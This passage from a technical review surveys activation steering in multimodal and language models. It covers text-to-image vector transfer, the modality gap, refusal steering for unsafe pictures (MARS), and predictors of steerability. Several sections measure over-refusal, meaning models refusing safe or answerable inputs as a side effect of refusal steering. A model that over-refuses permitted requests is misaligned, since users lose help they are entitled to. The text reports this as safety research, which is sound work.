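| Unmodified model | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Steering | 21.9% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Instruction to refuse without enough evidence | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Instruction and steering | 49.2% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |

Steering had the smallest effect, but the effect carried over to other prompts. Suresh and colleagues tried seven prompts with each model, varying the instructions before or after the question. The refusal rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in 20 of them.

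The experiment compared the vector with a random one and with one computed from shuffled labels, both at the same layer and strength. The real vector produced 4.9 to 11.9 points more refusals than either control, and neither control significantly increased refusals. This is good evidence that the direction matters, although the experiment used only one vector of each kind per model and tested the controls with only two of the seven prompts.

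A refusal doesn't prove that the model detected what was missing. When steering turned an answer into a refusal, the response cited insufficient evidence in 43–82% of cases and mostly gave no clear reason in the rest. Steering also turned 2.0–4.9% of all responses from refusals into answers. With fine-tuning instead of steering, almost a third of InternVL3-2B's responses combined a refusal with an attempt to answer.

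The steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe a picture, and their accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point. So a fixed vector without a gate doesn't always cause over-refusal, at least at moderate strength.

But requests for a description are very different from the questions the vector was meant to affect. Even the fine-tuned models, which refused about 90% of unanswerable questions, refused none of the 176 requests for a description. A better test would use answerable questions about small or partly hidden details, where unnecessary refusals would be most likely.

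## Whether a direction found in text works on images, and the reverse

Contrasting sentences are easier to make than corresponding pictures, so a vector computed from sentences would be especially useful if it also worked on images.

### Text vectors in vision-language models

Most vision-language models start from a language model trained only on text. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) computed vectors in the original language model and added them to the vision-language model built from it. In a small demonstration, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. As they strengthened the vector, the model's most likely colour word changed to "orange" and then to "red".

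The steering vectors for the main experiments come from sentences that each contain an anchor word for a concept, such as counting or spatial relationships. An anchor for spatial relationships might be "above". Each vector is the average activation of the anchor words minus the average activation of the other words in the same sentences. The spatial vector therefore separates words about position from other words, but it doesn't separate left from right, so it should make position in general more prominent rather than favour a particular answer.

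They chose the layer and steering strength on 500–600 questions per task from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, and used 150 others for the final scores. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write 30 instructions and kept the one that worked best on the first set of questions. The table shows accuracy on questions about spatial relationships.

| Model | No steering | Best instruction | Steering text tokens | Steering image tokens | Steering both |
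|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

The largest gain was 7.3 points, or 11 of the 150 questions. For counting, the best gains from the same method were two to four questions, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement on spatial questions came from steering the text tokens. So the strongest results show that a text vector still works on text tokens after a model has been trained to process images, but they are weaker evidence about whether it works on image tokens.

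Gan and colleagues then used the same layers and strengths on five other datasets. Difference in means raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the instructions. The largest gain was for Idefics3 on CLEVR, where the model counts objects in simple computer-generated scenes. Its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%, although steering had hardly improved its counting on CV-Bench. Gan and colleagues suggest that the gain was so large because CLEVR tests counting alone. But without steering, Idefics3 did better on the harder Super-CLEVR (66.5%) than on CLEVR, so something other than poor counting, such as the form of its answers, may have lowered its unsteered CLEVR score.

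The main comparisons don't include random vectors. A vector for attributes also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relationships, which is some reason to doubt that the gains depend on which concept the vector represents.

### Four combinations in three unified models

Unified models that use the same weights for text and images allow a stricter test. Zeng and colleagues used UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion), which all generate text and images one token at a time. For each of eight concepts, they computed one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of pictures. They then used each vector to steer both text and images.

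The table shows recovery, which is the success of the transferred vector divided by the success of the native vector. The native vector is computed from the same kind of data as the output. The last column shows the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors.

| Concept | Text to images, UniAR | Images to text, UniAR | Text to images, all models | Images to text, all models | Similarity, UniAR |
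|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Age | 1.29 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Chaos | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Depth | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Left or right | 0.07 | – | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 | |

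The UniAR columns are for the middle layers, and the columns for all models average over early, middle and late layers. In UniAR, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images and 74% on text. The text average leaves out the left/right concept, where even the native vector barely worked. Leaving that concept out of the image average too raises it to 95%, so transfer from text to images was clearly easier than the reverse.

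Emotion transferred best overall, with a recovery of 0.95 both from text to images and from images to text. Left-right position failed almost everywhere. One likely reason is that the image vector averages over all the patches, so moving an object from one side to the other hardly changes it. Steering also adds the same vector to every patch, which doesn't directly indicate where the object should go. This failure is consistent with the gains Gan and colleagues found on spatial questions, because their vector represents position in general.

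The size vector found in text worked well on images, but the one found in images worked poorly on text. The picture pairs may be partly responsible, because the editing model had to make an object fill more of the frame to make it larger, and it did the same to bring an object nearer. The image vector may therefore partly represent closeness, which a judge looking for larger objects in a text wouldn't count.

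Text vectors steered images best at the middle layers in all three models. But image vectors steered text best at early layers in UniAR, with an average recovery of 0.96, and at late layers in Emu3.5 and Liquid, with averages of 0.87 and 0.91.

Text vectors also had to be applied at higher strengths than image vectors to change images. Zeng and colleagues tested text vectors at strengths up to 15 in UniAR, 5 in Emu3.5 and 1.5 in Liquid, and image vectors at strengths up to 10, 1.5 and 0.5 in the same three models.

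### Why a transferred vector can seem better than the native one

At the middle layers, the average recovery from text to images was 1.23 in Emu3.5 and 1.29 in Liquid, which suggests that text vectors steered images better than native image vectors did. These ratios are inflated because the native image vectors were weak in both models. Multiplying the average recovery by the native vectors' average success score gives a rough estimate of how well the text vectors worked: 0.54 in Emu3.5, 0.55 in Liquid and 0.70 in UniAR. UniAR's transferred vectors were therefore probably the strongest, although its recovery was the lowest of the three.

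A second measure supports this. Zeng and colleagues made two edits of each unsteered picture, one towards each extreme of the concept, and measured which edit the steered picture resembled more. UniAR's pictures moved furthest, while those from Emu3.5 and Liquid moved only a few points on a 100-point scale, whether the vector came from text or images.

It isn't clear why the image vectors are weak, but noise isn't the main problem. Vectors computed from two random halves of the pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, except for the image vectors for emotion and left-right position in Emu3.5 and Liquid. How the models represent pictures may matter more. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder trained to match images with language, while Emu3.5's and Liquid's are trained to reconstruct pixels. The average difference between edited pictures may then mostly represent changes in appearance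 that don't steer the concept well.

### Separate regions, partly similar directions

Text and images can share a steering direction even when they occupy separate regions of the activation space. The distance between these regions is called the modality gap. Suppose sad sentences have the activation (−1, 0) and happy sentences (1, 0), while sad pictures have (4, 3) and happy pictures (6, 3). A happy picture is much closer to a sad picture (distance 2) than to a happy sentence (distance 5.8). But happy minus sad is (2, 0) in both cases, so adding the vector found in sentences to a sad picture's activation would give a happy picture's activation.

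Zeng and colleagues found a gap of this kind in all three models. In UniAR, the average activation for happy pictures was 53 times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad pictures. For the other concepts, the ratio ranged from 7 to 40. The method exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the happy and sad pictures show the same scenes, and because each sentence's activation comes from its last word while each picture's is averaged over all its tokens. But randomly chosen text and image tokens are also separated. After subtracting the overall mean, the average cosine similarity was 0.17 between text tokens, 0.16 between image tokens and −0.17 between a text token and an image token.

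In UniAR, the difference vectors were partly aligned, with similarities between 0.14 and 0.60 for five concepts. Similarities between random vectors would mostly fall within 0.03 of zero. In Emu3.5, the similarity was close to zero for every concept except colour.

Text and image vectors can still transfer when they are not closely aligned. UniAR's two depth vectors are almost at right angles, yet each recovered at least 85% of the native effect. In Emu3.5, the text vector for age has a similarity of only 0.07 with the image vector, but it made people in pictures look older or younger more reliably than the image vector did. Later layers can evidently respond similarly to different directions.

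Across all models, Zeng and colleagues found a moderate correlation between similarity and recovery, with a Spearman coefficient (which compares rankings) of 0.38. They left out left-right position. The separate results vary a lot:

| Model and direction | Correlation with recovery | Correlation with the transferred vector's own success |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR, text to images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR, images to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
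| Emu3.5, text to images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5, images to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid, text to images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid, images to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Zeng and colleagues point out that the correlation with recovery is strongest in the direction where each model's native vectors work best, which makes the ratio more reliable. But the last column doesn't depend on native vectors, and only UniAR's text-to-image result is strong there. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because each correlation uses 21 points from seven concepts at three depths, and results for the same concept at different depths are unlikely to be independent. With only seven independent points, a Spearman coefficient would need to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant.

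Combining the text and image vectors did not steer text better than the text vector alone, as it might have if the two contained different parts of the same concept. The success score was 0.56 with the text vector, 0.47 with the image vector and 0.55 with an equal mixture. Mixing the text vector with a random one still gave a score of 0.50.

### Refusal directions and the modality gap

The modality gap doesn't affect a method that adds a fixed vector, but it can mislead a method that first measures the activation. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, ran into this problem when they tried to make vision-language models refuse to describe unsafe pictures. They computed a refusal direction r of length 1 from harmful and harmless text requests, then used

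h′ = h + α(h·r)r

which pushes an activation towards refusal if h·r is positive and away from it if h·r is negative. In the example above, replace "happy" with "harmful" and "sad" with "harmless", so that r = (1, 0). The product h·r is then −1 for harmless text and 1 for harmful text, as it should be. But it is 4 for harmless pictures and 6 for harmful ones, so the method pushes both towards refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, the real model refused 96.4% of safe pictures.

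Their method, MARS (modality-agnostic refusal steering), estimates the offset by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no content to judge, and subtracts it before measuring. If the average in the example is (5, 3), harmless pictures get −1 and harmful ones get 1. MARS steers only if the result is positive. It then moves the activation along r by its distance to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text requests and one for refused ones. An activation that is barely on the refusal side therefore gets a full-sized push. MARS chooses the layer using text data and the coloured images, so it needs no unsafe pictures.

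| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

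Subtracting the offset was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. A low refusal rate on safe pictures doesn't rule out side effects. Qwen3.5 refused almost none of them, but its accuracy on MMMU's exam questions fell by 12.6 points, which D'Incà and colleagues attribute to over-refusal.

The same text direction also raised the refusal rate for unsafe videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. The main video results don't include harmless videos, so some of the increase may be over-refusal.

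### Why two studies disagree about transfer from images to text

According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li (2026) found in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* that text vectors steer images well in unified models, but image vectors have little effect on text.

They worked mainly with BAGEL, whose architecture is very different. According to *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), BAGEL uses separate weights for understanding and generation, both in the feed-forward networks and in computing queries, keys and values. The two parts exchange information only through attention. With separate weights, one could in principle rotate all the activations used for generating pictures and adjust the weights to match. The pictures would stay exactly the same, but a text vector would no longer point in a useful direction. Shared weights rule this out, because any rotation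 would have to apply to text as well.

This could explain why transfer is harder in BAGEL, but not why it works only one way. Wang and Li also found limited transfer from images to text in models that generate both text and images one token at a time, like the three that Zeng and colleagues tested.

The data and tasks differed as well. Wang and Li computed both kinds of vector from minimal text inputs, which may have made their image vectors less precise than the ones Zeng and colleagues computed from edited pictures. Wang and Li also tested text with fixed-answer questions, which require one particular word to become more likely than another, whereas in free text a concept can appear anywhere.

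Zeng and colleagues asked UniAR whether a shot was taken from above or below while steering it with a camera vector computed from images. The model answered "above" at every steering strength, and swapping the two words in the question had more effect than steering. But a motion blur vector, also computed from images, raised the probability of "blurry" from 6% to 99% when the model completed "the runner looks".

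The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Zeng and colleagues also found that transfer from images to text was weaker on average, and recovery at the middle layers was only 0.59 in Emu3.5 and 0.39 in Liquid. Their most favourable results come from UniAR, which they chose after trying several other models, including BAGEL, partly because quick tests of transfer looked promising. Running each study's data and tasks on the other's models would show which difference between the studies matters most.

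Research on training has found a similar asymmetry. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that learning language and image understanding helps a model generate pictures, while learning to generate pictures helps very little in return. The effect of training also depends on architecture. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), joint training improved understanding but worsened generation in a model with shared weights, and did the opposite in a model with separate weights for each modality. These studies examined training, not steering, so they make the asymmetry in steering more plausible but don't explain it.

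### When formal language changes people's clothes

A vector for formality found in text can also change images, even though formal language, unlike happiness, has no obvious visual counterpart. Zeng and colleagues computed the vector from formal and informal sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". When they used it to steer UniAR's text, a dinner invitation opened with "Dear" instead of "Hey", and the number of contractions in 20 outputs fell from 49 to zero. When they added it to image tokens, people in the images wore suits, shoes became dress shoes and laundry was neatly stacked, although the prompts mentioned neither clothing nor formality.

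The model may have a general concept of formality that covers both language and clothes. Or the vector may include associations with offices and ceremonies, because formal sentences tend to appear in texts about them. The sentence pairs can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because the sentences in each pair have the same literal meaning but may suggest different settings to a reader. At high strengths, the vector also changed the meaning of text, not just its style. For example, an apology for a noisy party came to include the claim that "the noise was not my fault".

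Results with other vectors from text suggest that associations strongly influence how a vector changes an image. The English–French vector made people look more feminine, although femininity isn't part of the ordinary meaning of "French". An English–Chinese vector computed the same way mostly added lettering to the pictures.

A direction found in images can also affect text. When Zeng and colleagues steered text with a vector for low image resolution, the model produced shorter, vaguer descriptions (36 words instead of 65 in one case) and statements that it wasn't sure what it was doing. Other vectors of the same magnitude, including random ones, left the answers at 57–73 words, so the effect is specific to this vector. But vague writing is arguably a consequence of seeing a blurry picture rather than the text equivalent of low resolution.

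Someone who wants formal pictures may not need to know which interpretation is right, as long as the side effects are acceptable. But claiming that the model uses one concept for text and images would also require evidence that a vector found in images works on text. For example, one could compute a vector from pictures of the same people in suits and in sportswear, then test whether it removes contractions from emails without moving the story to an office.

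## Predicting whether a direction will work

Most research on predicting when steering will fail concerns language models, often tested on multiple-choice questions. Early papers reported the average effect over many inputs, but Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the average can hide many inputs on which steering has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. For some behaviours, the effects formed two clusters, and sometimes one of them was below zero.

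The failures followed a pattern. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B-Chat were usually easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat too (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though the models differ in size and training. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt also tended to be easy to steer when the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour. Vectors transferred somewhat worse between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved differently under them. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

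### Agreement among the training pairs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined whether the contrastive pairs used to compute a steering vector explain why steering is unreliable. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions per behaviour. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

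Steering worked better when the paired differences d_i pointed in similar directions. The measure is the mean cosine between each difference and their average v:

A = (1/n) Σ_i (d_i·v) / (‖d_i‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose three pairs give the differences (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. Their average, v, is (0.73, 0). The cosines between v and the three differences are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so their mean, A, is 0.73. If the second difference is (−0.6, 0.8) instead, v shrinks to (0.33, 0), the cosines become 1, −0.6 and 0.6, and A falls to 0.33. The negative cosine means that adding v pushes the second example against its own difference.

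Even unrelated differences get a score above zero, because each one is part of the average it is compared with. With n unrelated differences of equal length in thousands of dimensions, A is about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 pairs and 0.32 for ten, so a small set of pairs can look more coherent than it is. Comparing each difference with the average of the others avoids this.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also measured how many pairs it takes to compute a stable vector. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs that included the same 150. Behaviours that could be steered well needed fewer pairs.

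High agreement can also be misleading. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. When an instruction for or against the behaviour came before the question, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were usually enough for a stable vector, but these vectors steered no better than the others. This is probably because an instruction adds something similar to every difference, whether or not it affects the answer. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours whose pairs were made the same way than for comparing ways of making pairs.

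### Separation of the two classes

Braun and colleagues also projected the activations onto v and measured how far apart the two classes were:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions along v with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 when both are 2. If the positions are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the means would misclassify about 2% of examples in the first case and 31% in the second. Behaviours with a high d′ were easier to steer, and steering moved fewer inputs the wrong way.

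The direction used for this measurement matters. Braun found that trained classifiers could completely separate the two classes even for behaviours that steered badly, although the gap between the classes was smaller for those behaviours. A classifier's perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence that steering will work.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested such predictors on six newer language models and 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

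SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The denominator of SNR adds the variances of all coordinates in both classes. If v = (2, 0) and each class has a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second, SNR is 4/8 = 0.5 and d′ is 2. More variation in the second coordinate would lower SNR but leave d′ unchanged.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, measured as the slope of the logit difference. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for the dataset, so SNR can help to choose a layer as well as a behaviour. The mean cosine predicted steerability almost as well. In artificial data with a known true direction, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the estimated direction v matched it.

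Part of the correlation with steerability may be an artifact of the measures. Classes that are further apart give a longer v, which gives a steeper slope even if its direction is no better. The share of inputs that move the wrong way depends much less on length, so Braun and colleagues' result for that share is more convincing.

### Whether the output depends on the direction

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applies a language model's output layer directly to activations from earlier layers and counts how often the right word ranks first. The highest count at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a target word. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation was 0.86–0.91 in five models. Continents were easy to steer, for example, but steering had little effect on odd versus even numbers.

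But across five less similar tasks, such as arithmetic and capital cities, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The score can rank similar concepts, but a threshold that works for one type of task may not work for another. The score also requires a concept that corresponds to a single word.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in three language models, the direction that detected a concept best was never the one that steered it best. In a test across layers for truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations.

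### Forecasts from the first few words

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the result of each steering attempt. They generated 1.42 million steered answers with three small language models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as successfully, too weakly or too strongly steered. Only 11–23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method, partly because the tests included many unsuitable strengths. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, but the range that worked varied widely between concepts. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to steer than behaviours such as asking a clarifying question.

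Their predictor, SteerBoost, generates up to six tokens with steering, then runs the unsteered model on the same tokens. A classifier compares the activations from the two runs, including how closely the change still points along v in later layers. Its accuracy is measured by macro-F1. For each of the three labels, F1 combines precision P (the share of predictions that are right) and recall R (the share of actual cases found):

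F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For concepts that were not in the training data, SteerBoost's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels) was about 0.72 with difference-in-means vectors and 0.65–0.69 with probe directions. SteerBoost correctly labelled 87–93% of the attempts that were too strong, but mislabelled 20–37% of the successes as too weak. Steering strength alone could account for some of the score, because weak and strong steering tend to fail in different ways.

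SteerBoost can't predict whether a vector will work before steering starts, because it needs the first steered tokens. It is more useful for finding a strength. Trying up to 20 of the 45 strengths, most promising first, found a working strength almost as often as trying all 45, with 11% as many generated tokens. A judge still had to check the completed answers.

### Crowded features in sparse autoencoders

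A sparse autoencoder's weights alone give some indication of how much steering strength its features need. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the lowest strength at which each feature raised a language model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B but only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it vanished at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B.

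Khan and colleagues propose that steering with one feature also strengthens its neighbours, which helps if they promote refusal too. If so, crowded features may also have more side effects, but the study didn't test this. Because the researchers first selected refusal-related features that affected the output, the result mostly concerns how strongly to steer with a feature that already works.

### New prompts and new models

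In practice, users can't adjust the steering strength for every prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each method at one fixed strength, chosen on separate data. It checks whether steering controls a language model's behaviour, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the control still works when the prompt changes.

The summary covers refusal in four models, steered with difference in means and a related method, ITI. All eight combinations of model and method failed the test of control, which has several requirements, but steering could still have an effect. In Gemma-7B, for example, difference in means raised accuracy on the refusal questions from 32% to 54%. Difference in means preserved general abilities well enough in all four models, but ITI didn't in any of them.

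The robustness results are harder to interpret. Each score is the average probability of the intended answer with a changed prompt, divided by the average with the original prompt, and only the lowest score counts. In all eight cases, the lowest score came from writing the prompt in Base64, which turns text into apparently random characters. The probability then fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give, so the models may have been unable to read the question. Difference in means in Gemma-7B was the only combination to pass, but it also started with the lowest probability (0.58), so it had the least room to fall. Giving the model a role to play, a more realistic change, had effects ranging from −0.15 to +0.13 across refusal and hallucination.

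Ding and colleagues also found a case in which steering still moved the activations in a consistent direction after the prompt changed, but no longer controlled the answer. A consistent shift in the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work when the prompt changes.

A method that works on one model can also fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 language models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods take activations from prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and insert them into prompts without examples. Neither uses contrastive pairs. The table shows how often the inserted activations recovered a given share of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in the prompt.

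| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination of model and task. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in the models' architecture that explained the failures. They also tested ten models with DoLa, a method that compares a model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer. It made the first Llama model's answers considerably more truthful but helped little in most of the others. So a method still needs testing on each new model, even though Tan and colleagues found that largely the same behaviours were steerable in two models.

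### Which predictors could work for images

Agreement and separation require only recorded activations, so researchers can also compute them for vision-language models and image generators. But the correlations above come from text, and the same values may mean something different for images. For example, if an editing model leaves a similar trace in every picture it edits, agreement may rise for the same reason as with the added instructions. Averaging activations over image patches can also hide a small object. In a diffusion model, the measurements may differ between denoising steps.

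Experiments on images show that a direction can look promising and still steer poorly. In Zeng and colleagues' study of three unified models, most image vectors were nearly the same when computed from either half of the pairs, yet they steered poorly in two of the models. Similarity between text and image vectors only moderately predicted transfer, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy poorly predicted how well its features steer.

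Measuring what the output depends on may work better. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, ask a vision-language model a fixed question, such as which word best describes an object's colour. They then approximate the language model by a matrix J, which converts a small change s in the object's average image token into a change in an activation near the output. The logit of word t changes by about

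w_t·(Js)

where w_t is the vector that the output layer uses for that word. The direction that raises the logit fastest is therefore Jᵀw_t. They report that directions found this way steered better than earlier methods with 256 times fewer training images.

One could use the same formula to check any other vector before steering, by comparing its predicted effects on the intended word and on unrelated words. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and steering often requires large ones.

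The other predictors depend more on the type of model. Applying the output layer early could work in a vision-language model, but a diffusion model has no output layer that turns its patches into words. SteerBoost's approach could also suit vision-language models, since they generate answers token by token. For an image generator, one could stop after a few denoising steps and use Yamamoto and colleagues' activation reader to check whether the concept is likely to appear. The crowding of decoder directions is easy to compute for image dictionaries, but Khan and colleagues tested it only for refusal in text.

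### Checks before relying on a vector

Suppose someone wants to use a vector meant to make faces look older. The first two checks below need no steered pictures, so they can reject a bad vector with little compute.

1. Compare each pair's difference with the average of the others. A negative cosine may reveal a bad edit, or a second form of the concept, such as grey hair in some pairs and wrinkles in others.
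2. Project the activations for new pictures onto the vector and compute d′. If old and young faces overlap, try another layer or better pairs.
3. Try a range of strengths on a validation set, from no visible effect to broken pictures. A strength in the middle of a wide range that works is safer than an isolated peak.
4. Fix the strength and test it on new pictures, including kinds that were missing from the pairs, such as drawings or faces in profile. Count the faces that look younger separately from those that don't change. Thirty successes in a row would still be possible with a true failure rate of 10%, since 0.9³⁰ is about 4%.
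5. Repeat the test with random and shuffled-label vectors of the same length. If the real vector were no better than 19 such controls, it would still beat all of them one time in 20.
6. Apply the vector where age is irrelevant. For a generator, this could mean pictures of landscapes and lettering. For a vision-language model, it could mean counting objects, reading signs and refusing harmful requests.

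*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compares a vector's success with its side effects by dividing the gain in the target word's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. For completing sequences such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at the best layer for the output test and zero at the middle layer, a common default. It is best to report the gain and the divergence separately too, because a vector that does almost nothing can have a high ratio if its side effects are even smaller.
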